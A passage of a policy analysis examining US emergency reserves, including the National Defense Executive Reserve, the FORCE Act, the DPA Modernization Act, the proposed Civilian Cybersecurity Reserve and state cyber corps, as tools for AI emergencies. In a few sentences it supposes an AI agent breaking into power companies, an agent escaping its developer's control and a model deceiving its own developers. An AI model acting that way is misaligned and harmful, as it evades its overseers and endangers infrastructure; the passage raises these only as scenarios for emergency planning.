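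They would be less experienced than academy graduates with five years of service, and someone would have to keep any clearances current. Many might also join AI companies, which would risk double-counting. OPM lists OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta and xAI among the Tech Force's initial partners.

The Tech Force is also trying out a way to borrow more experienced people from partner companies. Managers take unpaid leave and keep company shares that they have earned but not yet received. The Justice Department approved this in March 2026, although Nextgov/FCW reports that it makes ethics experts nervous. In May, more than 15 managers were in the hiring process, and the first was about to start. A reserve of AI company employees would face the same problem with shares, so its planners could learn from how well this arrangement works.

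## The National Defense Executive Reserve

Congress never created the National Reserve Digital Corps or the Digital Service Academy, but federal law already provides for the National Defense Executive Reserve, which dates from the 1950s and consists of outside experts who would take government posts in an emergency. Its legal basis is section 710(e) of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense. Congress therefore doesn't have to create the reserve, but it does have to keep renewing the Act, which is next due to expire on 11 December 2026.

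### Who can join

The Department of War's recruitment page, *National Defense Executive Reserve (NDER)*, describes a reserve of people with recognised expertise who would take executive positions in the federal government during a national defense emergency. "Recognised expertise" could easily include AI, but "executive positions" is more restrictive. The head of safety at an AI company would fit, but it's less clear that the law covers an engineer who would work out how thieves copied a model. In an AI emergency, the government would probably need more engineers than executives.

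The government can also bring in such people under a separate power in the Act to employ people of outstanding experience and ability (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). So the reserve mainly adds the chance to prepare people in advance.

### From the Korean War to Homeland Security

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. It modelled the Act on the emergency powers of the Second World War, many of which had lapsed after 1945. The original Act let the President ration consumer goods, fix prices and wages, and requisition property. According to Neenan and Nicastro, it also allowed for a voluntary reserve of private-sector executives available for emergency federal jobs. Such a reserve made sense for a war economy because the government would suddenly need people who knew how to run steel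 mills and railways, but would have little use for most of them in peacetime. Congress let the controls on prices, wages and credit lapse in 1953, but kept the reserve.

President Eisenhower formally set up the reserve by executive order in February 1956, and President Johnson replaced that order in 1964. In June 1994 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12919, which covered the government's other powers under the Act as well as the reserve, and had FEMA coordinate the reserve. President Obama replaced that order in March 2012 with Executive Order 13603, which still governs the reserve and puts the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of guidance.

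Under the 2012 order, any agency may set up a unit of the reserve, but none has to. An agency head can activate a unit once the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined in writing that an emergency affects the national defense and that the agency needs the unit. The agency head must notify the President's homeland security adviser before activating it. Activation doesn't require a presidential declaration or a public announcement.

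On paper, this is one of the quickest activation procedures of any reserve, because two officials could complete it in an afternoon. Any serious delay would come from later steps, such as getting reservists released by their employers and cleared.

### What GAO found in 1983

It isn't clear how many members the reserve had at its peak, but by the early 1980s it was in poor shape. Congress asked GAO to examine the programme, which FEMA then ran. FEMA had been trying to revive it, and in 1982 had updated the regulations, issued new identification cards and started work on a training plan. GAO's *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (1983) nevertheless reported five problems:

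- Few agencies took part, and overall membership was low.
- Some agencies made much more effort to recruit than others.
- Most units did not train regularly.
- The programme had minimal funding.
- FEMA's central database of members was inaccurate and incomplete.

Of these problems, the database could have done the most damage in an emergency. An untrained executive could still have been useful after a day or two of briefing, but FEMA couldn't have called someone at all if it had the wrong phone number or didn't know that they had joined. The database also made the other problems harder to notice, because nobody could be sure how many people the reserve had.

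These problems probably reinforced each other. Busy executives have little reason to stay involved in a programme that never trains them, and an agency with few members has little reason to pay for training. It was also hard to tell that the reserve was failing, because a standby reserve is supposed to be idle most of the time, whereas a permanent office that did no work would eventually attract complaints.

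The audit is more than 40 years old, so it's weak evidence about the reserve's condition today but better evidence of what can happen to a reserve that agencies are free to ignore. The reserve had existed for 27 years by then, and many officials in that period took the possibility of a major war very seriously. An AI reserve could be neglected in the same way if its first few years passed without an emergency.

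### Whether anyone has ever activated it

There is no clear evidence that anyone has ever activated the reserve. The Department of War describes the reserve's members as on call but doesn't mention ever calling them, so it's hard to know how many would come.

The COVID-19 pandemic would have been an obvious time to use the reserve. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act heavily, and Congress provided $10 billion for this in 2021 alone. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how the government prioritized vaccine contracts and paid companies to make more medical supplies, and how FEMA allocated scarce equipment and made agreements with manufacturers. It doesn't mention any use of the reserve, which probably played no part, or a very small one.

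The government doesn't seem to have had all the people it needed. The Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA thought it might not have had enough properly trained staff to manage its use of the Act, which may have confused other agencies. Executives from medical supply companies could have helped with much of this work, and a working reserve would have trained them in advance for very similar work.

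There are a few possible explanations. Agencies may not have had units with suitable members, or officials may not have known about the reserve. Agencies may also have had easier ways to get help, such as hiring people directly or borrowing staff from companies. The first explanation would fit the pattern GAO found, but it's hard to choose between the three without evidence from the officials involved.

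### The current call for members

The reserve isn't completely dormant. The Department of War is inviting senior civilian experts from outside government to express interest in joining its unit. They would provide strategic expertise, analysis and rapid support in an emergency. Candidates apply by filling in a web form with their name, email address and a message.

The office that issued the invitation is responsible for industrial policy and says it is recruiting to help revitalise the defense industrial base, so it is likely to look for people who understand factories and supply chains. Some of them might know a lot about AI chips or data centres, which could help the government trace or shut down a large computing cluster. Fewer would know how to investigate a model that was behaving dangerously.

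The page leaves out most of what a potential member would want to know, including the minimum number of days, the rate of pay, the time limit for reporting to work and whether members need security clearances. The department has its own instruction for running the unit and sits on an interagency committee for the reserve, so some of these details may exist elsewhere. An AI company's lawyers would want to see them before letting a senior employee sign up.

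An agency could start a National Defense Executive Reserve unit for AI emergencies under existing law, though it would need money, a manager and some flexibility about what counts as an executive position. The on-call AI reserve that the Office of Personnel Management briefly advertised in December 2026 could be set up this way, but it isn't clear whether the administration is considering this.

### What the FORCE Act would change

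Representatives Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced H.R. 3561 in May 2025 to rebuild the reserve. The bill, titled the *Federal Overhaul of Reserve Command Executive Modernization Act* (2025), or FORCE Act, would replace section 710(e) with a more detailed section.

The new reserve would be for private citizens with "unique expertise" who volunteer for temporary federal positions. The positions would no longer have to be executive ones, so agencies could recruit engineers and researchers as well as managers. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security would each have to set up a unit, and the President could add other agencies.

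The bill would address most of the problems that GAO found in 1983. The Office of Personnel Management would write one set of rules for all units on how to advertise for, select and pay members. The rules would also cover how often members should train and whether they should get security clearances before an activation. Permanent employees would manage each unit. Members would have the same job protection as FEMA's reservists.

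The bill doesn't specifically require an accurate central list of members, although the rules could. It also leaves some of the most important decisions to the Office of Personnel Management. For example, the rules could delay clearances until after activation, and a member might then work for months before seeing classified evidence.

The reserve could draw on the Defense Production Act Fund, which pays for projects such as mineral and munitions production. The fund can carry over up to $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next. The bills to create a digital reserve corps proposed $30 million, or 4% of that amount, so the fund could probably cover a modest reserve. But the bill doesn't set aside any money for the reserve. The Secretary of Defense manages the fund, and a small reserve that might not be used for years would have to compete with much larger projects.

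### A test that only the President can meet

The FORCE Act would make the reserve harder to activate than it is now. It sets three conditions:

1. The President must make the decision personally and can't delegate it.
2. The President must have declared a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. That law requires presidents to specify which emergency powers they intend to use, and the President must have named activation of the reserve as one of them.
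3. The President must publicly determine that activating the reserve is necessary to support the national defense.

This wouldn't necessarily take long. A President who had already decided to act could probably meet all three conditions in a single proclamation. If an emergency was already in force, the President could add the reserve to it with a later order.

The best argument for such a strict test is that it would stop presidents from using the reserve as a shortcut in normal times. Activation would put people from private companies in federal jobs, where they might influence contracts or regulations that affect their employers. The sponsors say in the bill that they want controls set up in advance to avoid conflicts of interest. Making the President answer publicly for each activation is one such control.

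But the test fits a war or a major hurricane better than an AI emergency. At the start of an AI incident, officials may not know whether they are dealing with a national emergency or a minor malfunction. They would want AI experts to help them decide, but under the FORCE Act they couldn't activate the reserve until the President had declared the emergency.

The public determination could also hamper an investigation. Suppose thieves have copied a company's model and don't know that anyone has noticed. Investigators might want a few days to trace the copy before saying anything in public. The President wouldn't have to give all the details, but announcing the activation of a unit of AI security specialists would be a fairly strong hint that the theft had been discovered.

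The Defense Production Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so it should cover an AI agent that was attacking power companies. It might take more argument to cover a model that was behaving dangerously inside its developer's own data centre.

Agencies could get around some of these problems. The bill allows training and exercises without an activation, so officials would at least know whom to ask. Agencies could also bring in members another way, such as by appointing them as special government employees. That would work well for a handful of advisers, but if agencies had to do it for everyone, the reserve would be little more than a list of contacts.

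### Up to 450 days to set up the units

The FORCE Act would give the Office of Personnel Management 270 days from enactment to issue its rules. The three departments would then have 180 days to establish their units, for a total of about 15 months. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due by 28 September 2027 and the units by 26 March 2028.

The units might still have few members ready to work on that date. The bill sets no minimum size and no deadline for recruiting, clearing or training anyone. If a department found its first members on day 450 and started their Top Secret vetting then, at the current average of 148 days the vetting would finish on day 598, after nearly 20 months. A well-organised department could save time by recruiting while it waited for the final rules. But agencies often miss deadlines like these, and the bill has no penalty for being late.

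The transition could also leave a gap, because the bill would repeal section 710(e) immediately and has no provision for transferring existing members to the new reserve. The Department of War might have to sign up its current members again under rules that didn't yet exist.

The bill does include one good way to test the new units. Within about 18 months of enactment, the President would have to develop a voluntary agreement that uses at least one of them. Voluntary agreements give companies some protection from antitrust law when they work together for national defense. The President's agreement could cover recovery from a catastrophic cyberattack or another defense problem the President chooses.

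A President could choose AI emergencies as the subject of an agreement. It might set out how rival AI companies would share information about a stolen model and which of their employees would join the government's response. Companies would have to decide in advance whom they could spare, which would help reduce double-counting.

### The DPA Modernization Act

Congress has made more progress with a larger bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would renew and revise the whole Defense Production Act. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in February 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. They included Nunn, which suggests that he saw the bill as a better chance to revive the reserve. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 and reported it to the full House in April.

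Like the FORCE Act, it would open the reserve to private individuals with "unique expertise", which the bill doesn't define. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reserve's units would work on skills shortages, supply chains and the government's overall strategy for using the Act. They would also report to a new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology, which would consider AI among other fields.

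This is the only version of the reserve directly connected to AI, but it isn't designed for AI emergencies. The subcommittee would study how government and industry can use new technologies to become more efficient and fill gaps in supply chains. Members with these duties might be very good at finding scarce chips, but few would have practised responding to a stolen model or an agent that had escaped its developer's control.

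The subcommittee would also belong to the Defense Production Act Committee, which has struggled to do its job. Congress created the committee in 2009 and told the President to appoint an executive director, but no President did, and Congress later dropped the requirement. H.R. 7688 would give the post to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, who already has many other duties. More usefully, the bill would require the committee's annual report to Congress to include an overview of what the reserve had done, which would make it harder for the reserve to decline unnoticed.

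| | Current law | FORCE Act | DPA Modernization Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | People of recognised expertise, for executive positions | Private citizens with unique expertise, for federal positions | Private citizens with unique expertise |
| Who decides there is an emergency | Secretary of Homeland Security | President, who must declare it | President |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force until 11 December | Introduced in May 2025 | Reported to the House in April 2026 |
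| Expiry date | 11 December 2026 | Same as the rest of the Act | 30 September 2031 |

As of August 2026, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Davidson also tried to add the text to the annual defense bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), but the outcome is unclear. If neither bill has become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal.

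### A reserve that can expire

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 times that Congress has renewed parts of it since 1950, or about once every 17 months. Four sections are permanent, including the one on voluntary agreements. Section 710(e) is temporary, so the reserve loses its legal basis when the temporary parts of the Act expire.

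This happened as recently as October 2025. The Act reached its expiry date on 30 September 2025 without an extension, and most of it lapsed until November. Since then, Congress has extended it for a few months at a time:

| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most of the Act lapsed until November |
| 30 January 2026 | Congress extended it in December 2025, in the annual defense act |
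| 30 September 2026 | Congress extended it four weeks early, in a temporary funding law |
| 11 December 2026 | No extension as of 5 December |

The latest extension was one sentence in a long bill to keep the government open. It moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed the bill on 1 September by 370 votes to 48, and it became law the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October, the administration was still using the Act to offer up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

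Section 710(e) is therefore still in force as of 5 December 2026, but it expires in six days, on the same date that government funding runs out. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that lawmakers expect another temporary funding bill rather than a full budget, and that the White House has suggested a new deadline of 31 March 2027. Congress could easily extend the Act in the same bill, as it did in September, but then an unrelated dispute over wildfire money or missile defense, for example, could cause the reserve's legal authority to lapse.

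A short lapse wouldn't destroy the reserve. Agencies would still have their lists of members, and members would presumably keep any clearances they had. But agencies would lose their authority under the Act to train members or call them up, and would have to find another way to hire them. It isn't clear what would happen to reservists already at work.

Congress often fixes a lapse by backdating the renewal. The Act expired in October 1990, and Congress renewed it in August 1991, effective from the original expiry date. Backdating may have solved some legal problems, but it couldn't have helped an agency that wanted to activate its unit during the lapse, which covered the whole of the Gulf War.

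The FORCE Act wouldn't solve this problem, because it would put the new reserve in a temporary part of the Defense Production Act without exempting it from expiry. The rules on voluntary agreements would be permanent, so an agreement could outlast the reserve units meant to carry it out.

Short extensions are especially bad for a new reserve. The four most recent expiry dates, from September 2025 to December 2026, all fall within 437 days, less than the 450 days the FORCE Act would allow for setting up its units. An extension to 31 March 2027 would add only 110 days. The DPA Modernization Act's five-year extension would give agencies much more time to recruit and train before the next deadline. That might help the reserve more than any of the bill's changes to its duties.

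## The proposed Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve

The Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve is a proposed pool of cybersecurity specialists, many of them former government staff, who would work for the federal government for up to six months after a serious cyberattack. It would be smaller and more specialised than the National Defense Executive Reserve. Unlike the National Reserve Digital Corps, it wouldn't require members to work a minimum number of days every year, so it is closer to a standby reserve.

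Congress has debated versions of a Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve since 2021. The main proposal, for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has never become law. Congress has authorised the Army to try its own version, but there is no clear evidence that the Army has started.

### Two recommendations from March 2020

The idea comes mainly from the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service, which Congress had asked to review the military draft and other kinds of service. Its final report recommended a pilot cybersecurity reserve. According to C4ISRNET's *Commission suggests creation of civilian cybersecurity reserves* (2020), the pilot would have been open to former civilian cybersecurity staff of the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, and to qualified people leaving the military. Members would have had to return full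 time if an agency's leader decided they were needed. The commission argued that the reserve would also give taxpayers more value from the training they had already paid for.

In the same month, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to devise a national cyber strategy, recommended only that Congress assess the need for a military cyber reserve. Such a reserve could provide surge capacity and use its members' links with private companies. Senators later cited both reports in support of a civilian reserve, although only the first had proposed one. They also dropped the most forceful feature of that proposal. Joining would be voluntary, and the main bill doesn't say what would happen to a member who refused a call.

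### What happened to the bills

The first bill, S. 1324, originally covered both Homeland Security and the Defense Department, as the struck-out text in the U.S. Senate's *Civilian Cyber Security Reserve Act* shows. The Senate's homeland security committee approved an amended bill in July 2021. The version the Senate passed in 2022 covered only CISA and didn't become law.

Senators Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried again in March 2023 with two bills. S. 885 would have created a reserve at CISA, and S. 903 would have created one for the Army. The homeland security committee approved S. 885 by 10 votes to 1 that May. In July, the senators offered the CISA version as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to the Congressional Record (2023).

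The fiscal year 2024 defense act authorised the Secretary of the Army to pilot a civilian cybersecurity reserve, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025), which tracks the Solarium Commission's recommendations. Ma counts this as progress but doesn't mention any recruits.

The latest version is section 372 of H.R. 5442, which Representatives Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, and Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced in September 2025. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Inspired to Serve Act of 2025* (2025), would put many of the National Commission's ideas into law at once, including proposals on civics lessons, the Peace Corps and draft registration. The House sent it to 13 committees, and bills sent to that many rarely move quickly. It isn't clear whether any of the committees has acted on it. Like the bills to revive the executive reserve,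 it will lapse if it hasn't passed by early January 2027.

### How the CISA reserve would work

CISA leads the federal response to major cyberattacks. The fullest account of the reserve proposed for CISA is *Department of Homeland Security Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023), the report on S. 885 by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

After a "significant incident", CISA's director could activate up to 30 reservists at a time by appointing them to federal jobs for up to six months. The director would have to notify Congress of each activation but wouldn't need the President to declare an emergency. This threshold is much lower than the FORCE Act's, and it suits incidents that officials don't yet understand.

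Kamarck and Theohary quote a 2016 presidential directive that defines significant cyber incidents as those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, or public health and safety, among other things. An AI agent's break-ins at power companies would meet that definition, and so would the theft of a dangerous model, but a model deceiving its own developers might not count as a cyber incident.

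Membership would be by invitation. CISA would give priority to people who had worked for the executive branch or served in uniform, but former federal contractors and former state and local government staff could also join. Current executive branch employees and members of the Selected Reserve (part-time military reservists who train regularly) could not join. Excluding them prevents some double-counting, since the government would already be relying on both groups in a national emergency.

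CISA would have to screen candidates for any topic or product that might create a conflict of interest before appointing them, and reservists would have to report any conflict that came up later. This looks more workable than the blanket clause in the digital corps bill because CISA could ask about the particular incident. If attackers had got in through a company's software, for example, CISA could keep that company's engineers away from decisions about whom to blame while still using them elsewhere. But screening takes time, and CISA can't finish it until it knows what the incident involves.

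CISA would pay for any security clearances, and the Labor Department would write job protections at least as strong as those for military reservists. The bill leaves other questions to a study, including pay, training and possible penalties for members who don't respond.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, CISA would have to begin the study by 2 March 2027, send Congress a plan within a year of starting it, and issue its guidance by 1 January 2029. The pilot would end four years after CISA established it, although reservists already at work could finish their terms. The bill authorises no additional money.

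One of the bill's better features is its annual briefings. CISA would have to tell Congress how many people had joined the reserve and whether it had provided extra capacity during significant incidents, which would make it hard to present an inactive reserve as a success.

### Why former officials could start sooner

Former officials can start useful work sooner after activation. Someone who left CISA a year ago already knows how the agency divides up an investigation, which tools it uses and whom to call at a power company. They would need an account and a briefing on the facts, but not two weeks to learn how government works. They have also been through federal vetting, and renewing a clearance should usually be easier than getting a first one.

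These advantages fade as tools change and colleagues leave. The House bill requires previous government service but doesn't limit how long ago it ended, so a member might have left government 15 years earlier. Occasional exercises would help and would also let CISA identify members whose knowledge was out of date.

A reserve would now have more former insiders to recruit. Ma reports steep cuts to CISA's workforce and budget, including a White House proposal to eliminate about a third of the agency's jobs. Some of those who left would presumably make excellent reservists, though others may not want to return to an employer that recently pushed them out. The cuts also make a reserve harder to use, because 30 new arrivals need permanent staff to direct them.

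Choosing reservists for an AI emergency involves a trade-off between familiarity with government and familiarity with AI. If a company's AI model were stolen, former CISA staff could work out how the thieves had entered the network and whether they were still there, but few would know how to judge what the model could do. The bill would let CISA invite people who know both fields, but there can't be many of them, and some probably now work for the AI companies that would need them most.

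### The Army version and the 2025 House bill

The U.S. Senate's *Department of Defense Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023), or S. 903, would let the Army activate up to 50 people to support U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations. They could help attack foreign networks and defend the department's own.

The Army could use the reserve without waiting for an incident, because the bill's purposes include solving "cyber workforce-related challenges", which could easily mean filling vacancies. The bill gives no preference to former officials, and the Army could set its own qualifications without asking the Office of Personnel Management, so it could recruit directly from technology companies. However, many of its recruits would need their first security clearance and a longer introduction to the work.

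A reserve of 50 people wouldn't change much in an ordinary year. Kamarck and Theohary put the Cyber Mission Force, Cyber Command's 133 operational teams, at about 6,000 people, so the reserve would add less than 1%. It would matter more if the Army used it to find people with rare skills, such as an understanding of how AI agents attack networks.

The House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency each set up a reserve. Every member would need previous government or military service, cybersecurity expertise and an active security clearance.

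| | S. 885 | S. 903 | H.R. 5442, section 372 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where members would work | CISA | US Cyber Command | Homeland Security or the National Security Agency |
| Most people active at once | 30 | 50 | No limit |
| Longest appointment | Six months | 180 days | "Temporary", with no set length |
| Incident needed first | Yes | No | No |
| Government experience | Preferred | Not required | Required |
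| Clearance | If the job needs one | If the job needs one | Active clearance required |
| Penalty for not responding | CISA to study | None specified | Optional |
| Money | No new money | Existing Army funds | Whatever sums are necessary |

Requiring an active clearance would remove one of the slowest steps, but it would reduce the number of eligible people. Many people who leave government for ordinary technology jobs no longer have a clearance. The agencies could sponsor them again, or they could recruit people whose current jobs require a clearance, such as contractors' staff. Those contractors may well be helping with the same incident, in which case activating their employees would add few people.

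The House bill also comes closest to the National Commission's idea of a reserve that can compel people to return. Each agency could divide its reserve in two, with better benefits for members who promise to come when called. Members who broke that promise could have to repay benefits, lose credit towards a federal pension or lose their security clearance. For someone who works for a defense contractor, losing a clearance could mean losing their regular job. That is a much stronger threat than the fine in the digital corps bill, and it might deter people who already have a clearance from joining.

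### What 30 reservists would cost

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the cost of S. 885 at $65 million over fiscal years 2023 to 2028. Its estimate, which the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs printed with its report, has two parts:

- Reservists would cost $55 million. The office assumed that each one would cost about $440,000 a year, similar to a member of CISA's existing Cyber Defense Teams. About half of this is salary and benefits, and the rest pays for network sensors, other equipment and software licences.
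- Management would cost $10 million, mostly for ten new permanent employees to handle recruitment, training, logistics and clearances.

The office expected the reserve to start work in 2025, so its estimate is low for the early years. By 2027 and 2028, with the reserve at full strength, the estimate rises to $18 million to $19 million a year, or $600,000 to $633,000 for each of the 30 posts. Management costs account for only part of the gap between that and $440,000 per person. Thirty people at $440,000 would cost $13.2 million, but the estimate includes $16 million a year for the reservists. The office doesn't explain the extra $2.8 million, which may reflect inflation and the cost of training people who aren't active.

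The biggest assumption is that CISA would keep all 30 posts filled all the time. The reserve would then add 30 full-time equivalents to CISA's staff, with the people changing every few months. It would also have no surge capacity, because CISA couldn't activate a 31st person when a serious attack came.

S. 885 requires a gap of at least 60 days between appointments, so a member could serve at most about 180 days in every 240. To keep all 30 posts filled, CISA would need at least 40 members even if everyone returned as soon as the rules allowed, or 60 if each served six months a year.

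A reserve that worked only when activated would cost less than one that worked all year, but it's hard to say by how much. The budget office says that costs would fall in proportion if CISA activated fewer people. On that basis, activating all 30 people for three months a year would cost $3.3 million, plus $2 million to $3 million for management. But CISA might have to buy sensors and licences in advance. If it paid for a full year of equipment for all 30 posts, the total would be roughly $10 million to $11 million, more than half the cost of a year-round reserve.

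Even the full cost of $19 million is only about 0.7% of the $2.7 billion budget that, according to Ma, a House committee approved for CISA in 2025. But since the bill authorises no additional money, CISA would have to take the funds from something else while its budget was shrinking, and it might reasonably prefer to keep 30 of its permanent staff.

### The Defense Department's missing study

While senators were drafting these bills, Congress was also waiting for the Defense Department to say whether it wanted a reserve. Section 1730 of the fiscal year 2021 defense act required the department to assess the need for "a uniformed, civilian, or mixed cyber reserve force" in a major national cyber emergency, and its own ability to attract people from private companies, according to Mayer Brown's *The US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021 Cybersecurity Provisions* (2021).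 The National Security Archive's *Cyberspace Solarium Recommendations in FY21 National Defense Authorization Act* confirms that the section enacted a Solarium Commission recommendation.

The study was due in September 2022, but the department failed to produce it. In December 2022 Congress responded by withholding a quarter of the year's funding for the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy until the study arrived. (That is Kamarck and Theohary's account. Federal News Network reported that the restriction applied to the department's principal cyber adviser.)

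Congress also stopped relying on the department to do the work itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee had wanted a 50-person Army pilot that year, but the final act ordered that a federally funded research centre or another independent nonprofit assess whether a civilian reserve was feasible and advisable. The researchers had to consider whether enough qualified people would want to join, how likely the department was to use them, and how to handle clearances. According to Federal News Network, Congress had in mind a reserve whose members might serve for up to 365 days and help other agencies when necessary.

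The assessment seems to have taken more than three years. The agenda for the National Academies study *Organizational Models for the Cyber Forces of the U.S. Armed Forces* (2026) schedules Marie Baker of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to speak on 8 May 2026 about an independent assessment of a civilian cybersecurity reserve for the department. Fowler's 2018 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Assessing the State of Federal Cybersecurity Risk Determination*, describes the institute as one of the department's federally funded research centres, so this is very probably the assessment that Congress ordered.

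The assessment's conclusions don't appear to be public, and it isn't clear whether the department has sent it to Congress. S. 903 would have barred the Army from starting its pilot until Congress had received the assessment and the Army had followed it with an implementation plan within 180 days. If the final law kept this condition, the delay could explain why there is no sign of the pilot. If the department had delivered the assessment on the day of the presentation, the plan would have been due on 4 November 2026.

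The department had been slow to act on reserve cyber forces at other times too. DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pushing for more integration of National Guard, Reserve personnel* describes a House subcommittee's proposal to make the department explain which institutional obstacles had prevented change after three earlier laws. Those laws dealt mostly with military reservists, but a civilian reserve would have to go through the same department.

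### Why anyone would oppose it

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, was the only senator on the homeland security committee to vote against S. 885. Counting four absent members who recorded their support, 14 of the 15 members were in favour. The committee's report gives no reason for Paul's vote, and no opponent seems to have published a case against the bill. Paul's view matters more now because he became the committee's chairman in January 2025, and any new version for CISA would probably have to go through him.

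The budget office found that employers, who might object to holding jobs open, would face only a small cost because no more than 30 people could be away at once. That cost would be far below the $198 million a year at which federal law treats a burden on private companies as significant.

A better objection is that other organisations could do the work. US states already run cyber reserves, and the National Guard can serve both a governor and the President. In June 2026 a commission on a possible military Cyber Force recommended including 3,500 to 5,000 National Guard personnel and advised against a traditional reserve component, according to HSToday's *Cyber Force Would Need at Least $10 Billion Budget*. The commission was designing a military service, not assessing a civilian reserve. But Congress might see little need for 30 more people at CISA if the Guard had thousands of cyber personnel.

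The bill also does not address the problem that private employers may be relying on the same people in an emergency. In 2020 the United States had more than 500,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs, so taking 30 people out of the market would make no difference nationally. But a hospital dealing with the same attack could be much worse off if its best investigator had just left for CISA.

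## Cyber reserves that US states and other countries already run

While Congress has been debating a federal cyber reserve, US states have built small ones. Michigan, Ohio and Estonia recruit volunteers to help organisations deal with cyberattacks. The European Union instead pays security companies in advance to send responders when a government asks for them. Michigan's and Ohio's volunteers have worked on real attacks, so their experience provides evidence on what the sponsors of the federal bills could only guess at, such as how easily officials can activate a reserve and how many members stay active.

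### Michigan's Cyber Civilian Corps

Governor Rick Snyder launched the Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013. It was the first volunteer corps of its kind in the United States, according to the National Governors Association's *Re-Envisioning State Cyber Response Capabilities* (2022). The state planned ten teams of five, one for each of its economic regions, but dropped the regional teams because members could train together and examine a damaged network online.

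The corps did not respond to any attacks in its first few years. It could deploy only if the governor declared a state of cyber emergency, which never happened, according to Stateline's *Michigan governor signs volunteer cyber corps bill* (2017). The Michigan Legislature's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2017), which took effect in January 2018, removed this requirement. An organisation that has been attacked can now ask for help, and the state's technology department decides whether to send anyone. Volunteers accept each assignment in writing and may decline for any reason.

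The organisation texts a dispatcher at the state's cyber command centre. The police and the corps discuss whether the attack needs a criminal investigation and who should respond. If they agree to use volunteers, the corps's manager looks for members who are available, have the right skills and live close enough to visit if necessary.

This is probably the best evidence on how hard it should be to activate a reserve. The FORCE Act's requirement for a national emergency resembles Michigan's original rule, although presidents declare national emergencies fairly often. An AI reserve with a rule like this could easily miss the small, ambiguous incidents that would give its members practice.

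The corps is moderately hard to join. Applicants must live in Michigan, hold a basic security certificate and have at least two years' experience in information security. They need their employer's support and must be able to spend up to ten days a year on training and exercises. They also have to pass a criminal background check and four of five tests. Each test has 20 questions, a ten-minute limit and a pass mark of 85%. Several candidates have started the tests but never finished them.

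In 2016 a state commission recommended expanding the corps to 200 members, at a cost of $3 million a year for two years, or $15,000 per member each year. But the corps peaked at 97 members, removed dozens of inactive ones after an audit in 2019, and had just over 60 in the spring of 2022.

The audit probably weakened the corps very little, since people who had stopped taking part were unlikely to answer a call. It also gave Michigan a reliable membership list, which FEMA didn't have when GAO examined the executive reserve in 1983.

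The remaining members seem to be well qualified. When the state offered a professional security course, all 20 members who chose to take it passed the exam. Training took up half of the corps's budget in 2017, and the rest went to staff pay and materials, according to the National Governors Association's *Building a Civilian Cyber Corps* (2020).

By mid-2022 the corps had responded to a handful of incidents, the longest of which took two weeks. Even if ten volunteers had worked every weekday of that response, they would have supplied only 100 days of work, about 40% of what one full-time employee works in a year. That is tiny for a federal agency, but it could make a big difference to a small town with no security staff.

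### The Ohio Cyber Reserve

In October 2019, Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed the law creating the Ohio Cyber Reserve. The reserve is part of the state's militia and answers to the adjutant general, who also commands the Ohio National Guard, but its members are civilians who don't wear uniforms.

In *Ohio Cyber Programs and Resources*, Bell compares Ohio's cyber reserve to a volunteer fire department. Members work in regional teams from National Guard armories, and the state trains and equips them. They are unpaid when they train, mentor school students or check the security of local governments' networks, but the state pays them as civilian employees when it activates them. According to Chow, who covers Ohio's state government, members would also get leave from their regular jobs.

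The reserve requires more experience than Michigan does. Government Technology's *Volunteers to the Ready* reports that members must pass a test and have about five years of cybersecurity experience.

The Bond Buyer reported that Ohio's law provided $100,000 for fiscal year 2020 and $550,000 for fiscal year 2021, with an initial target of 50 volunteers. The second year's budget was $11,000 per planned volunteer. The proposed reserve at CISA would have cost at least $600,000 per post, but that estimate assumed reservists would work all year, while Ohio pays mainly for volunteers to be ready.

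By June 2023 the reserve had more than 100 volunteers and had responded to six incidents in its first three years, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. *Laying the Legal Foundation for Civilian Cyber Corps* (Razeeq, 2024) reports that the reserve had helped over 30 local governments, schools and critical infrastructure operators in three years. This larger figure covers a later period and probably includes security checks for organisations that hadn't been attacked.

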